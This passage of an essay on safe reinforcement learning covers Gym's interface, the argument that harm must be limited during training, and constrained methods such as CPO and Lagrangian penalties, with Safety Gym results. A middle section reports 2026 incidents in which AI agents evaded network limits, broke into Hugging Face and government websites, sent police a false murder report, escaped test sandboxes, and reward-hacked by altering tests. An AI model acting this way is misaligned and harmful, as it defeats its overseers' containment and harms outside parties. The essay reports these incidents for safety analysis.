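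Learning from pixels makes some safety rules harder to enforce. Enforcing a rule such as "stay a metre away from people" requires knowing where people are, and an array of pixels does not give their positions directly. Hunt and colleagues note that earlier methods with formal safety guarantees read the positions of objects from the simulator's internal state. They had to train a separate network to find the relevant objects before they could enforce such rules on a program that learns from images.

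### An interface with no place for cost

In 2016 OpenAI released Gym, a library that gave researchers many test problems in one standard form. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, list Atari games, Go on two sizes of board and simulated robots among its first environments. These cover most of the successes that Achiam and colleagues named a year later. A researcher could move a learning program from one to another by changing a name, since they all used the same command:

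`observation, reward, done, info = env.step(action)`

The program sends an action and gets back an observation, a reward, a flag indicating whether the episode is over, and a container for any other information, but no separate value for harm. A second command, `reset`, starts a new episode.

Gym's two measures of success also left out failures during learning. The first was the average reward per episode after learning, and the second was how long learning took, for example the number of episodes before a program reached 90% of the best known performance. Two programs that reach this mark after 1,000 episodes score the same on the second measure, even if one crashed ten times as often on the way. Brockman and colleagues mentioned connecting Gym to real robots only as a future plan.

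When Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, they kept the standard command so that existing programs would work with it, and they put the costs in `info`. Each kind of hazard had its own entry, such as one recording whether the robot had touched a fragile object, and another entry combined them. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, describes `info` as a place for diagnostic information that helps with debugging, learning and logging. A program written for Gym could run on Safety Gym, ignore `info` and never receive a cost. Ray and colleagues ran ordinary TRPO and PPO this way as a comparison, leaving the costs out of the reward.

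Other software is designed similarly. *dm_control* (2020), the paper on DeepMind's library of simulated control tasks, lists the step type, reward, discount and observation as the values an environment returns. The driving simulator MetaDrive also puts the cost in `info`, according to the *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* part of its manual.

Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that version 0.26 of Gym changed the format by splitting the end signal in two, to separate a true ending from a time limit. Every program that expected four values now had to accept five, none of which was a cost. Safety-Gymnasium, a later library for safety research, added a cost. Its page on PyPI, a repository of Python software, lists six returned values, with the cost directly after the reward.

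Gym influenced what researchers did by default, but it can't have created the assumption, because DQN and TRPO both came before it. Researchers could add a cost signal with a line or two of code, but anyone who wanted to study harm had to depart from the standard format and then compare results with papers that had not measured it. Ray and colleagues complained in 2019 that papers on safe exploration used different tasks and evaluation methods, which made it hard to tell which approach worked best.

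### Atari, Go and robots as an opening paragraph

Papers on safe reinforcement learning now conventionally list these successes. In 2016, Lipton and colleagues began theirs with Atari and Go, then described planned uses in robots and self-driving cars, and asked whether anyone could trust such agents "in the wild". Achiam and colleagues listed Atari, robots and Go in 2017. The next year, Pham and colleagues opened with video games played from raw pixels, Go, robot manipulation and whole-body control, then called safety a considerable challenge for real-world use.

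In each of these introductions, the authors cite the successes to show that the technology is powerful enough to leave the laboratory, then object that it is not safe enough. The argument is reasonable, but it groups very different experiments together. Lipton and colleagues' list of applications includes the driving system by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which had hard safety constraints in its planner. Achiam and colleagues cite the same system as earlier work on safety, so they recognized that some researchers had already worked on the problem.

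Ray and colleagues used a newer list, with Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and OpenAI's robot hand. They also noted that most of the successes had depended on simulators, where an agent's mistakes have no real consequences. The shorter versions leave out this qualification.

These papers are examples, so we can't tell from them how common the opening was. Other papers don't use it. Hunt and colleagues begin with raw sensor input and unsafe actions but name no games, and Zhou and colleagues mention robotics, navigation and generative modelling. The list of games also appears outside safety research. For example, Towers and colleagues mention Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 when introducing Gymnasium.

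*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the library with six returned values, opens instead with the dangers of deploying AI systems. But it repeats, almost word for word, a prediction Ray and colleagues made four years earlier, that training will move from simulators to the real world because the real world is so hard to simulate. Since then, HIL-SERL's arms have learned on real hardware, while GIGAFLOW's cars have driven only in simulation.

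## The argument that safety must hold during training

The prediction that training will leave the simulator is one step in a longer argument. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, made most of that argument, and Ray and colleagues added the prediction three years later. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked on both papers. Neither paper numbers its steps, but the reasoning runs as follows:

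1. An agent that learns by trial and error tries actions whose results it does not know, so some of its trials will do harm.
2. In a simulator, these trials harm nobody.
3. For some important tasks, nobody can build a good enough simulator.
4. Training for these tasks will therefore move into the real world.
5. Limits on harm must therefore hold while the agent learns, and not only afterwards.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), by Javier García and Fernando Fernández, reviewed years of work on the problem. It sorted methods into those that change the agent's objective, for example by giving more weight to bad outcomes, and those that change how the agent explores, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk. Its definition of safe reinforcement learning covers safety during learning, during use, or both, so a method could qualify without making training any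 safer. Amodei and colleagues referred readers to the survey but noted that nobody had yet tested the objective-changing methods with deep neural networks.

### Some trials will do harm

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Neither the ε-greedy rule nor R-max, which treats untried actions as if they were highly rewarding, attempts to avoid such an action. Amodei and colleagues thought more sophisticated exploration could be worse, because an agent that follows one bad plan for a long time may do more damage than one that acts at random.

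The best objection is that an agent need not start out ignorant. In the same paper's example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a book about them instead of a live one. A robot can likewise start from expert demonstrations and then explore only behaviour close to them. The robot arms in HIL-SERL started this way and learned most of their tasks within a few hours.

Demonstrations make harmful trials rarer, but they don't eliminate them. Suppose a robot learning without demonstrations needs 1,000 attempts and has a 1% chance of an accident on each. It will have ten accidents on average. If demonstrations cut both numbers by a factor of ten, to 100 attempts and a 0.1% chance, the robot still has a nearly 10% chance of at least one accident. That risk may be acceptable if the accident is a dropped stapler, but not if it is an injured person.

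Good demonstrations also contain little information about danger. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, observe that people never fly drones into obstacles they could have avoided, so recordings of human pilots contain no such crashes. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that safety violations are likely to be very rare in the operating records of industrial systems.

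### How far simulators can go

The second premise is hard to dispute for an Atari emulator or a physics simulator, where the agent's actions cannot affect anything outside the program. The premise is weaker when the agent's task is to operate a computer, because the agent then practices on a working computer, and its actions stay inside only if the barriers around that computer hold.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, at Google and DeepMind, argue for the third premise in detail. They considered systems from small drones to data centres and found that such systems rarely have a good simulator. Data centre cooling plants and soft objects that change shape are too complex to model properly. For a robot arm that has to assemble arbitrary objects, someone would have to model each object separately.

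Without a simulator, the agent has to learn on the system that people are already using, and often there is only one copy of it. Some systems accept a new decision only once an hour, or even once every few months. At one decision an hour, the 50 million time steps of simulated training for the GAE biped would take about 5,700 years.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list nine challenges for reinforcement learning on real systems. An algorithm has to learn from existing records and from few new trials, handle many continuous inputs and actions, and respect safety constraints. It has to cope with conditions that the sensors cannot detect, such as wear inside a motor, and with rewards that nobody has fully specified. It must also act in real time, tolerate delays, and produce decisions that its operators can understand. Many systems present all nine challenges to some degree. Operators often take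 the safety constraints for granted and never write them down, so they are difficult to build into an algorithm.

Results since 2019 support the opposite view for some tasks. ANYmal walked on real rough ground after training in simulation, and GIGAFLOW's policy did well on driving benchmarks. Ray and colleagues had acknowledged that transfer from simulation might work in some cases, and expected it to fall short mainly in very complex systems and in tasks centred on human-AI interaction.

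The walking robots therefore don't contradict them. Engineers can measure a motor's response and put it into a simulator, as Hwangbo's team did, but nobody has a comparable model of how a person will react to a robot. Driving is harder to reconcile with the 2019 prediction because traffic is full of people, although GIGAFLOW's simulated traffic contained no real ones. Simulators now cover more tasks than they did in 2019, but the third premise still looks right for tasks that depend on how people behave.

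### A drone that crashed 11,500 times

Some mistakes do little harm and teach the learner a great deal, which is the strongest objection to the fifth premise. Gandhi and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University deliberately crashed a small drone to teach it to fly indoors without hitting anything. They used a real drone because they doubted that simulation would be enough, as earlier tests of simulator-trained drones had taken place mostly in empty corridors.

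The drone, a hobby model with a protective hull, took off and flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, then returned to its starting point and set off in another direction. It crashed 11,500 times in 40 hours of flying across 20 indoor environments. Replacement hulls were cheap, so the researchers considered the cost of even a catastrophic failure negligible.

The accelerometer recorded the moment of each collision, which let the software label the camera images automatically. It labeled images from the start of a flight as showing a clear path and images from just before the crash as showing a blocked one, and discarded those in between. A network already trained to classify photographs then learned to estimate the probability that it was safe to fly straight ahead.

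To steer, the software ran the network on the whole image and on its left and right parts. If the whole image looked clear enough, the drone flew forward and turned at a rate proportional to

P(right) − P(left)

For example, the drone would veer right if its estimates were 0.8 for the right and 0.3 for the left. If the way ahead looked blocked, it stopped and turned towards the clearer side until it could go on.

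The researchers compared this system with one that estimated distances from a single camera image, and with people who steered using only the drone's camera view. The table shows the average distance the drone flew before a collision, in metres, over five flights in each place.

| Test location | Used in training | Distance-estimating system | Network trained on crashes | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
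| Corridor with glass doors | No | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor | Yes | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance | Yes | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Narrow hallway | No | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Narrow hallway with chairs | No | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
| Corridors with right-angle turns | No | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

The network trained on crashes flew two to nine times as far as the distance-estimating system. It flew farther than people did in both versions of the narrow hallway, but not nearly as far as they did in the other four places.

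This was supervised learning, since the drone received no reward and the network learned from labelled images. Gandhi and colleagues thought deep reinforcement learning would need too much data for the task. But the experiment is relevant to the fifth premise, because a rule against collisions would have prevented the drone from collecting the examples it needed most. QT-Opt's grasping network also learned far more from a mixture of sensible and partly random actions than from a cautious script alone.

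The fifth premise holds if it requires a limit on harm rather than a ban on errors. If each crash does almost no harm, even 11,500 crashes can stay below a reasonable limit on total harm. The same procedure with a heavy drone above a crowd would exceed any reasonable limit. But setting the limit requires knowing beforehand which errors do little harm, and Gandhi and colleagues knew this because they had chosen the drone and its hull.

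### Barriers around the learner

Another objection is that the limit does not have to be built into the learning algorithm. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the test suite by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, concedes this for a factory robot. A barrier around the arm, or a switch that stops it when someone comes near, would protect people even if the arm began by flailing at random. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter whose software overrides the learned policy whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground.

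Such measures work well when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every possible failure for an agent that runs a power grid or carries out search and rescue. Asking a person to approve each risky action may not work either, because the agent may act too often or too fast for anyone to check. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues accept that there may be a backup controller for emergencies, but think the learner should not depend on it.

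These are good reasons to want safer algorithms as well as barriers. But the five premises support only the conclusion that something must limit harm during training. Ray and colleagues argue separately that the limit has to be part of what the agent optimises.

### The 2019 prediction and language-model agents

The prediction has only partly held for robots, since most training for walking and driving still happens in simulation. But when OpenAI announced Safety Gym, it also mentioned applying reinforcement learning to "internet-based tasks", and Ray and colleagues included question-answering systems among their examples. By 2026, language models that use computers were the most serious test of the prediction.

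A language model is a neural network that estimates which piece of text, called a token, comes next. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text. It can then write by drawing one token at a time from its estimates. To turn the model into an agent, developers connect it to tools. When the model writes a command, software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. OpenAI's agents train with web browsers, tools for operating a computer and environments for running code, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

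The vocabulary of reinforcement learning applies directly to language models. The model is the policy, the text so far is the observation, and the next token or command is the action. An episode is one attempt at a task, such as repairing a faulty program. At the end, a grader, which may be a set of tests or another model, scores the attempt.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the repair. Two pass the tests and score 1, and the others score 0, so the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each score, which gives each successful attempt an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely, much as AlphaGo's policy network learned from won and lost games.

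The model samples each token from its estimated probabilities, so its attempts vary and it explores without an ε-greedy rule. Because it was pretrained on text, it mostly tries plans that resemble what a competent person might do, whereas an untrained robot arm moves at random. This is the strongest form of the objection to the first premise, but it also fits Amodei and colleagues' warning that a coherent bad plan can do more harm than random actions.

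A grader that checks only the outcome makes the problem worse. If one successful attempt repaired the program and the other altered the tests, both get an advantage of 0.75, and training encourages both. Altering the tests is reward hacking, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes as completing a task in an unintended and often risky way to earn more reward. OpenAI's boat did the same when it circled the lagoon for points.

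### One incident in training and several in testing

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got past the limits on its network access during a training task and reached a public chatbot, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the internet access as limited and cites OpenAI as saying it contained the incident. Of the incidents made public in 2026, this one best fits the five-premise argument because the agent was still learning and its action had an effect outside the training environment.

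The more damaging cases happened in evaluations, in which developers test what a model can do. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relays a TechCrunch report, agents that Anthropic was testing exploited weaknesses in websites, including some run by US government agencies. One agent sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder.

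In these cases the companies' barriers failed, but the harm did not come from exploration during learning. The behavior may still have begun in training. Anthropic blamed flaws in its training environments, which could have taught models that finding loopholes earns reward. If Anthropic is right, the models picked up the habit in tasks where it hurt nobody and caused harm only later, so a limit on harm during training would not have prevented it.

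### The training pauses

OpenAI first paused some training in the summer of 2026, when it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company was responding to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have cybersecurity abilities that OpenAI classes as critical.

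During the pause, OpenAI tightened its research environments and expanded its monitoring. Automated systems now examine what agents do with their tools and report signs of unauthorised access or destructive behaviour. OpenAI expects staff to pause any activity that likely violates a critical security boundary unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

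Thirty minutes may be quick for an investigation, but it is a long time for an agent that can issue commands continuously. This kind of monitoring can limit how long an incident lasts, but the barriers around the agent have to prevent the first harmful action.

Anthropic followed OpenAI at about the beginning of September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after agents in testing environments took unauthorised actions on the internet. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the delay was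 unrelated to any safety incident.

OpenAI paused again after the September training incident, stopping the training of its most capable models until 1 October. Both companies had stopped reinforcement learning because of what agents did in tests, but only OpenAI's second pause followed a reported incident in training.

### Safety cases and an offline web

On 28 September, while its training was still paused, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that equally rigorous arguments will be hard to make for AI,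 because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express. Under the guidelines, developers should check training tasks for ways to cheat and have graders penalise attempts to exploit them. They should also use models from the training run to attack their own barriers, store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and set up alarms that automatically pause a run. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model.

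The proposal resembles the requirement that every policy πₖ, not just the final one, stay within the limit, since developers would have to justify each decision to continue a run. But the measures The Indian Express describes do not include a number like d, the maximum expected cost. Reviewers would have to judge whether the evidence in a safety case is good enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi thought that full implementation would greatly improve on current practice, but did not know whether it would be sufficient.

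OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without giving its agents access to the live internet. They practise instead in what the company calls an "offline world", a stored and indexed collection of web material, where they can still use browsers and run code. OpenAI said that training and most evaluations do not need the live internet.

OpenAI tested the new barriers by having teams of agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including some that let them escape their isolated environments, and OpenAI said it fixed these. Separately, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes. By late October,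 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI said it relies more on barriers and monitoring during training because a model's alignment is "less certain" at that stage. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal agent evaluations until it is confident that it can control and track what the agents do.

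OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further around the beginning of December, proposing shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models crossed each threshold. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

### How closely events match the prediction

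Ray and colleagues were right that safety during training would become a practical problem, serious enough for a company to stop its most important training runs. However, they expected developers to train in the real world because simulators were inadequate. In September 2026, OpenAI was trying to keep an agent off the open internet, and the agent got through. The company responded by building a more complete substitute for the web, moving towards simulation.

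For OpenAI's agents, the incident is better evidence against the second premise than for the fourth. It is also a single publicly reported case, and most of what is known about it comes from the company. Engadget describes training without internet access as a change of policy, which suggests that some earlier training may have used live websites. If so, the prediction was closer to correct than the September incident alone indicates.

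Language-model agents also differ from robots in when they are most dangerous. A robot arm is most likely to hit something at the start of training, when it moves at random, and it usually has fewer accidents as it improves. QT-Opt's workspace boundaries stayed equally strong throughout training because practice at grasping did not help the arms cross them. An agent that gets better at programming may also get better at finding flaws in the software that contains it, so a barrier that held against an early version of the policy can fail against a later one. This is a good reason to test the barriers repeatedly with the newest model instead of approving them once.

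A reset also undoes less. The software can restore an agent's computer to its starting state in moments, but it cannot take back a message that has reached a stranger or the police. A robot's mistakes affect only the objects and people within its reach, whereas an agent with network access can affect computers anywhere.

Harm is also harder to measure for language-model agents than for robots. A sensor can detect when a robot arm touches something, and Safety Gym can add 1 to the cost whenever its robot enters a forbidden area. But somebody has to decide what a language-model agent's instructions permitted before counting its unauthorised actions, because the same command may be legitimate in one task and a break-in in another. OpenAI uses automated investigators for this, and a cost signal based on their reports would omit any violation they missed.

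## Training under constraints: methods and measured results

If designers can count harm, even roughly, they can set a limit on how much of it the learner may cause. The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Researchers have since trained neural networks under such limits on many simulated tasks. The methods that most reliably met the limit by the end of training usually gave up much of the reward, and several exceeded the limit earlier in training.

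### A limit on expected cost

A Markov decision process is the learning loop in mathematical form, including the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A CMDP adds one or more cost signals, C₁ to Cₘ, with a limit on each, d₁ to dₘ. The problem is then to

maximise J(π) subject to J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i from 1 to m

where J(π) is the expected return and J_Cᵢ(π) is the expected total of cost i. A delivery robot could have one limit on collisions and another on battery use. If there are few states and the designer knows all the probabilities, linear programming can find the best allowed policy. Achiam and colleagues wanted a method for problems far too large for that, such as controlling a robot with a neural network.

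Suppose the delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 on average but has a 0.2 chance of an accident, or a slow one, which earns 6 and has no accidents. The limit is 0.1 accidents per trip. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, then

expected reward = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

expected cost = 0.2p

The limit caps p at 0.5, so the best allowed policy tosses a fair coin before each trip and earns 8 on average. Every trip on the fast route still has twice the permitted risk, and the policy meets the limit only on average over both routes.

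### Can a penalty in the reward do the same job?

The designer could instead subtract a penalty of λ from the reward for each accident. The fast route is then worth 10 − 0.2λ and the slow one 6. The best policy always takes the fast route if λ is below 20 and always takes the slow one if λ is above 20. At exactly 20, both routes and every mixture of them are worth 6, so the even mixture is no better than any other policy.

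In 2021 David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo project, and three colleagues argued in *Reward is enough* that maximising a single reward could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. If so, a designer might hope to write safety into the reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that one number cannot adequately represent several separate goals, and that relying on a single number creates unacceptable risks of unsafe behaviour.

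The two-route example makes penalties look worse than they often are, because the robot has only two options. Suppose it can instead choose any speed x from 0 to 1, with a reward of 6 + 4x and an accident probability of 0.2x². The limit of 0.1 allows speeds up to about 0.71, which earns 8.8. An accident penalty of 14.1 makes that speed the best choice, so a single reward that includes the penalty can enforce the limit in this case.

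The right penalty, 14.1, is hard to find. With a penalty of 10, the robot drives at full speed and has twice the permitted number of accidents. With a penalty of 28, it slows to 0.36 and earns only 7.4. To calculate the right penalty, the designer would have to know how the risk rises with speed, which the robot has yet to learn. Ray and colleagues likewise object that a designer cannot convert a desired level of safety into a penalty and check it before training. They add that even a penalty that produces a safe final policy does not limit harm during training.

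Penalties work better when the harm is equivalent to a known loss of reward. If an accident only scratches the robot, and the repair is equivalent to losing 15 units of reward, the fast route is worth 7 after repairs and is the better choice. A limit of 0.1 would then prevent some worthwhile trips. A limit makes more sense for harm that no amount of reward should justify.

Achiam and colleagues tested fixed penalties in a simulated task called Ant-Circle. A four-legged robot, the ant, earned reward for running around a circle of radius 10 but incurred a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip 6 units wide. They trained it with TRPO, the trust-region method from the walking experiments, using different penalties per unit of cost. With a penalty of 1, the ant pursued reward and accumulated very large costs. With a penalty of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

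The second result is probably a failure of learning. Even with a penalty of 5, standing still should not be the best policy, because an ant can earn reward by running along the inside edges of the strip with little or no penalty. More likely, the ant was penalised while it was still learning to move, and settled on behaviour that avoided the penalty. A badly chosen penalty can therefore make the wrong policy optimal, or prevent the agent from finding the right policy even when that policy is optimal.

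Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *CRAX*, training seven safe reinforcement learning methods and ordinary PPO on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. One method subtracted the costs from the reward. Its final policies met the limit on 88% of the tasks at the easiest level, 38% at the middle level and 25% at the hardest. A method with a self-adjusting penalty met it on 88%, 100% and 100%. A fixed penalty retuned for each level might have done better, but retuning requires more training runs, each of which can cause harm.

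### A penalty that adjusts itself

Lagrangian methods, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, raise the penalty while the policy is over the limit and lower it while the policy is under. The policy is trained to maximise

J(π) − ν(J_C(π) − d)

where ν (nu) is the current penalty. After each policy update, the software changes the penalty to

νₖ₊₁ = max(0, νₖ + α(J_C(πₖ) − d))

where α sets how quickly it moves. The designer chooses the limit, d, and the software searches for the penalty.

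In the two-route example, suppose the penalty ν starts at 0 and α is 60. The robot takes the fast route, which has an expected cost 0.1 over the limit, so the penalty rises by 60 × 0.1 = 6. The robot keeps taking the fast route at penalties of 6, 12 and 18. At 24 it switches to the slow route, which has an expected cost 0.1 below the limit, so the penalty drops back to 18. The robot then alternates between the two routes. Its long-run average cost meets the limit, but the first four policies, and every second policy after them, have twice the permitted accident rate.

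Real policies change more gradually, but Achiam and colleagues saw a similar problem in the Lagrangian method they used for comparison. In Ant-Circle, it kept the cost near the limit until the ant learned to run, at around the 350th update. The cost then rose faster than the penalty could adjust. In two simpler tasks, starting the penalty at 1,000 kept the agent within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

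The speed of adjustment, α, also needs tuning. If it is too small, the penalty responds too late, and if it is too large, the agent becomes overcautious. To address this, later researchers borrowed the PID controller from industrial control. It sets the penalty according to the current excess, the accumulated excess, and how fast the cost is changing, so it can respond before the cost has been over the limit for long. In Tomilin and colleagues' experiments at the easiest level, the PID version exceeded the limit by less than the ordinary Lagrangian method on every task where either method exceeded it.

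### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to meet the limit, not just the last one. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization or CPO, adds a predicted cost to TRPO's update. At each step it looks for the policy that maximises

E[A(s, a)]

subject to

J_C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and a limit δ on the average KL divergence from the old policy. A is the advantage for reward, and A_C is the corresponding advantage for cost. The constraint starts with the old policy's measured cost, adds the predicted change, and requires the total to stay within d.

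Suppose the delivery robot currently takes the fast route on 40% of trips, for an expected cost of 0.08, which is 0.02 below the limit. Each extra percentage point on the fast route adds 0.002, so CPO lets the share rise by only ten points, to 50%, even if the trust region would have allowed 15. CPO recalculates the necessary penalty at every update, so the penalty does not have to build up over time.

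The prediction uses the states that the old policy visited, but the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how much damage this can do:

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest magnitude of the new policy's average cost advantage in any state. The experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, which makes the bound d + 5,629ε. If an unsafe step costs 1, the largest possible discounted total is 1 / (1 − 0.995) = 200. With d = 10, an ε of 0.034 raises the bound above this maximum, so it no longer excludes any possible cost. The theorem shows that smaller policy changes have a lower worst-case cost, but at these settings it gives little practical assurance.

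Achiam and colleagues derived an update that provably keeps the policy within the cost limit if the first policy is within it. That update penalizes policy changes so heavily that learning would be very slow, so CPO uses a trust region instead. To make the calculation practical, CPO treats reward and cost as linear functions of the network's parameters and estimates their slopes from a batch of experience.

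Those estimates can be wrong. Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 trips, 40 of them on the fast route, and has six accidents instead of the expected eight. CPO then estimates the cost at 0.06 and the risk of the fast route at 0.15. By these estimates, the fast route's share could rise by 27 points, but the trust region caps the increase at 15. The new policy takes the fast route on 55% of trips and has a true cost of 0.11, which is over the limit. If CPO estimates that no policy in the trust region meets the limit, it makes an update that only reduces cost.

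The researchers also added a safety margin. A small network predicted the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and in most of the tasks they added this probability to the cost. The cost therefore started to rise shortly before the agent reached an unsafe state.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested CPO on a point that moves in a plane, the ant and a simple humanoid. All three did the Circle task, and the first two also did a task in which they collected apples while avoiding bombs. In averages over five or ten training runs per task, CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout most of training. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit in the end but often overshot or overcorrected first. Ordinary TRPO exceeded the limit on all the tasks, which confirmed that the best unconstrained behaviour was unsafe. Without the safety margin,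 CPO still came close to meeting the limit.

CPO's results also depended on tuning. With the ant and the humanoid, one setting for estimating the cost advantages made the algorithm take unsafe steps, and the researchers found a better setting by trying three values. This search is harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot it would require running the unsafe setting to rule it out.

### Safety Gym and the price of safety

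Two years later, Ray and colleagues tested CPO and Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym, which has three simulated robots: a point, a small car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each can move to a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. In the harder versions, the robot has to avoid dangerous areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins, depending on the task. The layout changes every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe path. Simulated sensors detect each type of object separately, so the robot does not have to recognise a vase in a camera image.

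Each unsafe step added 1 to the cost, and the limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The researchers trained each algorithm three times on each of the 18 tasks with hazards, for 10 million steps with the point and the car and 100 million with Doggo. The table shows averages at the end of training, scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 1. "Violation" counts only the cost above the limit. If PPO's cost on a task were 125, for example, a violation of 0.593 would mean a cost of about 84.

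| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

This reversed the 2017 result. CPO kept most of the return but removed only about 40% of the violation, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the violation but lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of the return. Joshua Achiam, the lead author of the CPO paper, was also a joint first author of the new one, so the unfavourable result did not come from a rival group.

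Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the danger-predicting network used in 2017, but this may not explain much, because CPO nearly met the limit without it that year. They caution that they tuned all the algorithms by hand and that any of the results may fall short of an algorithm's best performance.

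The safety requirement explains only part of the three-quarters loss of return in the Lagrangian scores. Some loss is unavoidable, because a robot that goes around a hazard takes longer than one that drives through it. But TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher return and a smaller violation than PPO-Lagrangian, so part of PPO-Lagrangian's loss came from the algorithm. With the point robot, which is easy to steer, TRPO-Lagrangian achieved 0.565 of PPO's return. With Doggo, it achieved 0.054, and PPO-Lagrangian's return was zero. Ordinary PPO and TRPO taught Doggo to walk, and the point robot could learn to avoid hazards, but the constrained methods struggled to teach Doggo both at once.

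Tomilin and colleagues found that ordinary tuning can greatly affect results. On a task in which a point robot pushes a block, lowering PPO's clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three constrained methods from 25–34 to about 81. In a recorded episode of a navigation task, unconstrained PPO drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained policy went around most of the hazards and still reached 31 goals. The amount of reward lost to safety also depends on the safety limit. Lowering PPO-Lagrangian's limit from 25 to 15 reduced its reward much more than raising the limit from 25 to 35 increased it.

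### When the cost function is wrong

Like a reward, a cost function can leave out something important. In some of Safety Gym's easier navigation tasks, the designers deliberately included a vase that the robot can hit without incurring any cost. A robot in a real house would behave the same way if its designer had forgotten about vases, and it could break one on every trip without any safety cost being recorded.

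One objection is that constraints merely move the specification problem. Ray and colleagues reply that safety rules should transfer between tasks, and that researchers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture, without testing it, that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do will make both easier to learn, because each is a narrower problem.

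The reply is reasonable, but it does not fully answer the criticism. An agent trained to maximise reward within a cost limit will tend to use the whole allowance if doing so earns more reward. In the simpler tasks of 2017, CPO's cost settled almost exactly at the limit. For the same reason, an agent will also tend to cause harm that the cost function misses if that harm brings reward. The practical advantage of a separate cost is that a designer who notices the broken vases can add them to the cost without working out how many deliveries a vase is worth.

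### Why violations continue during training

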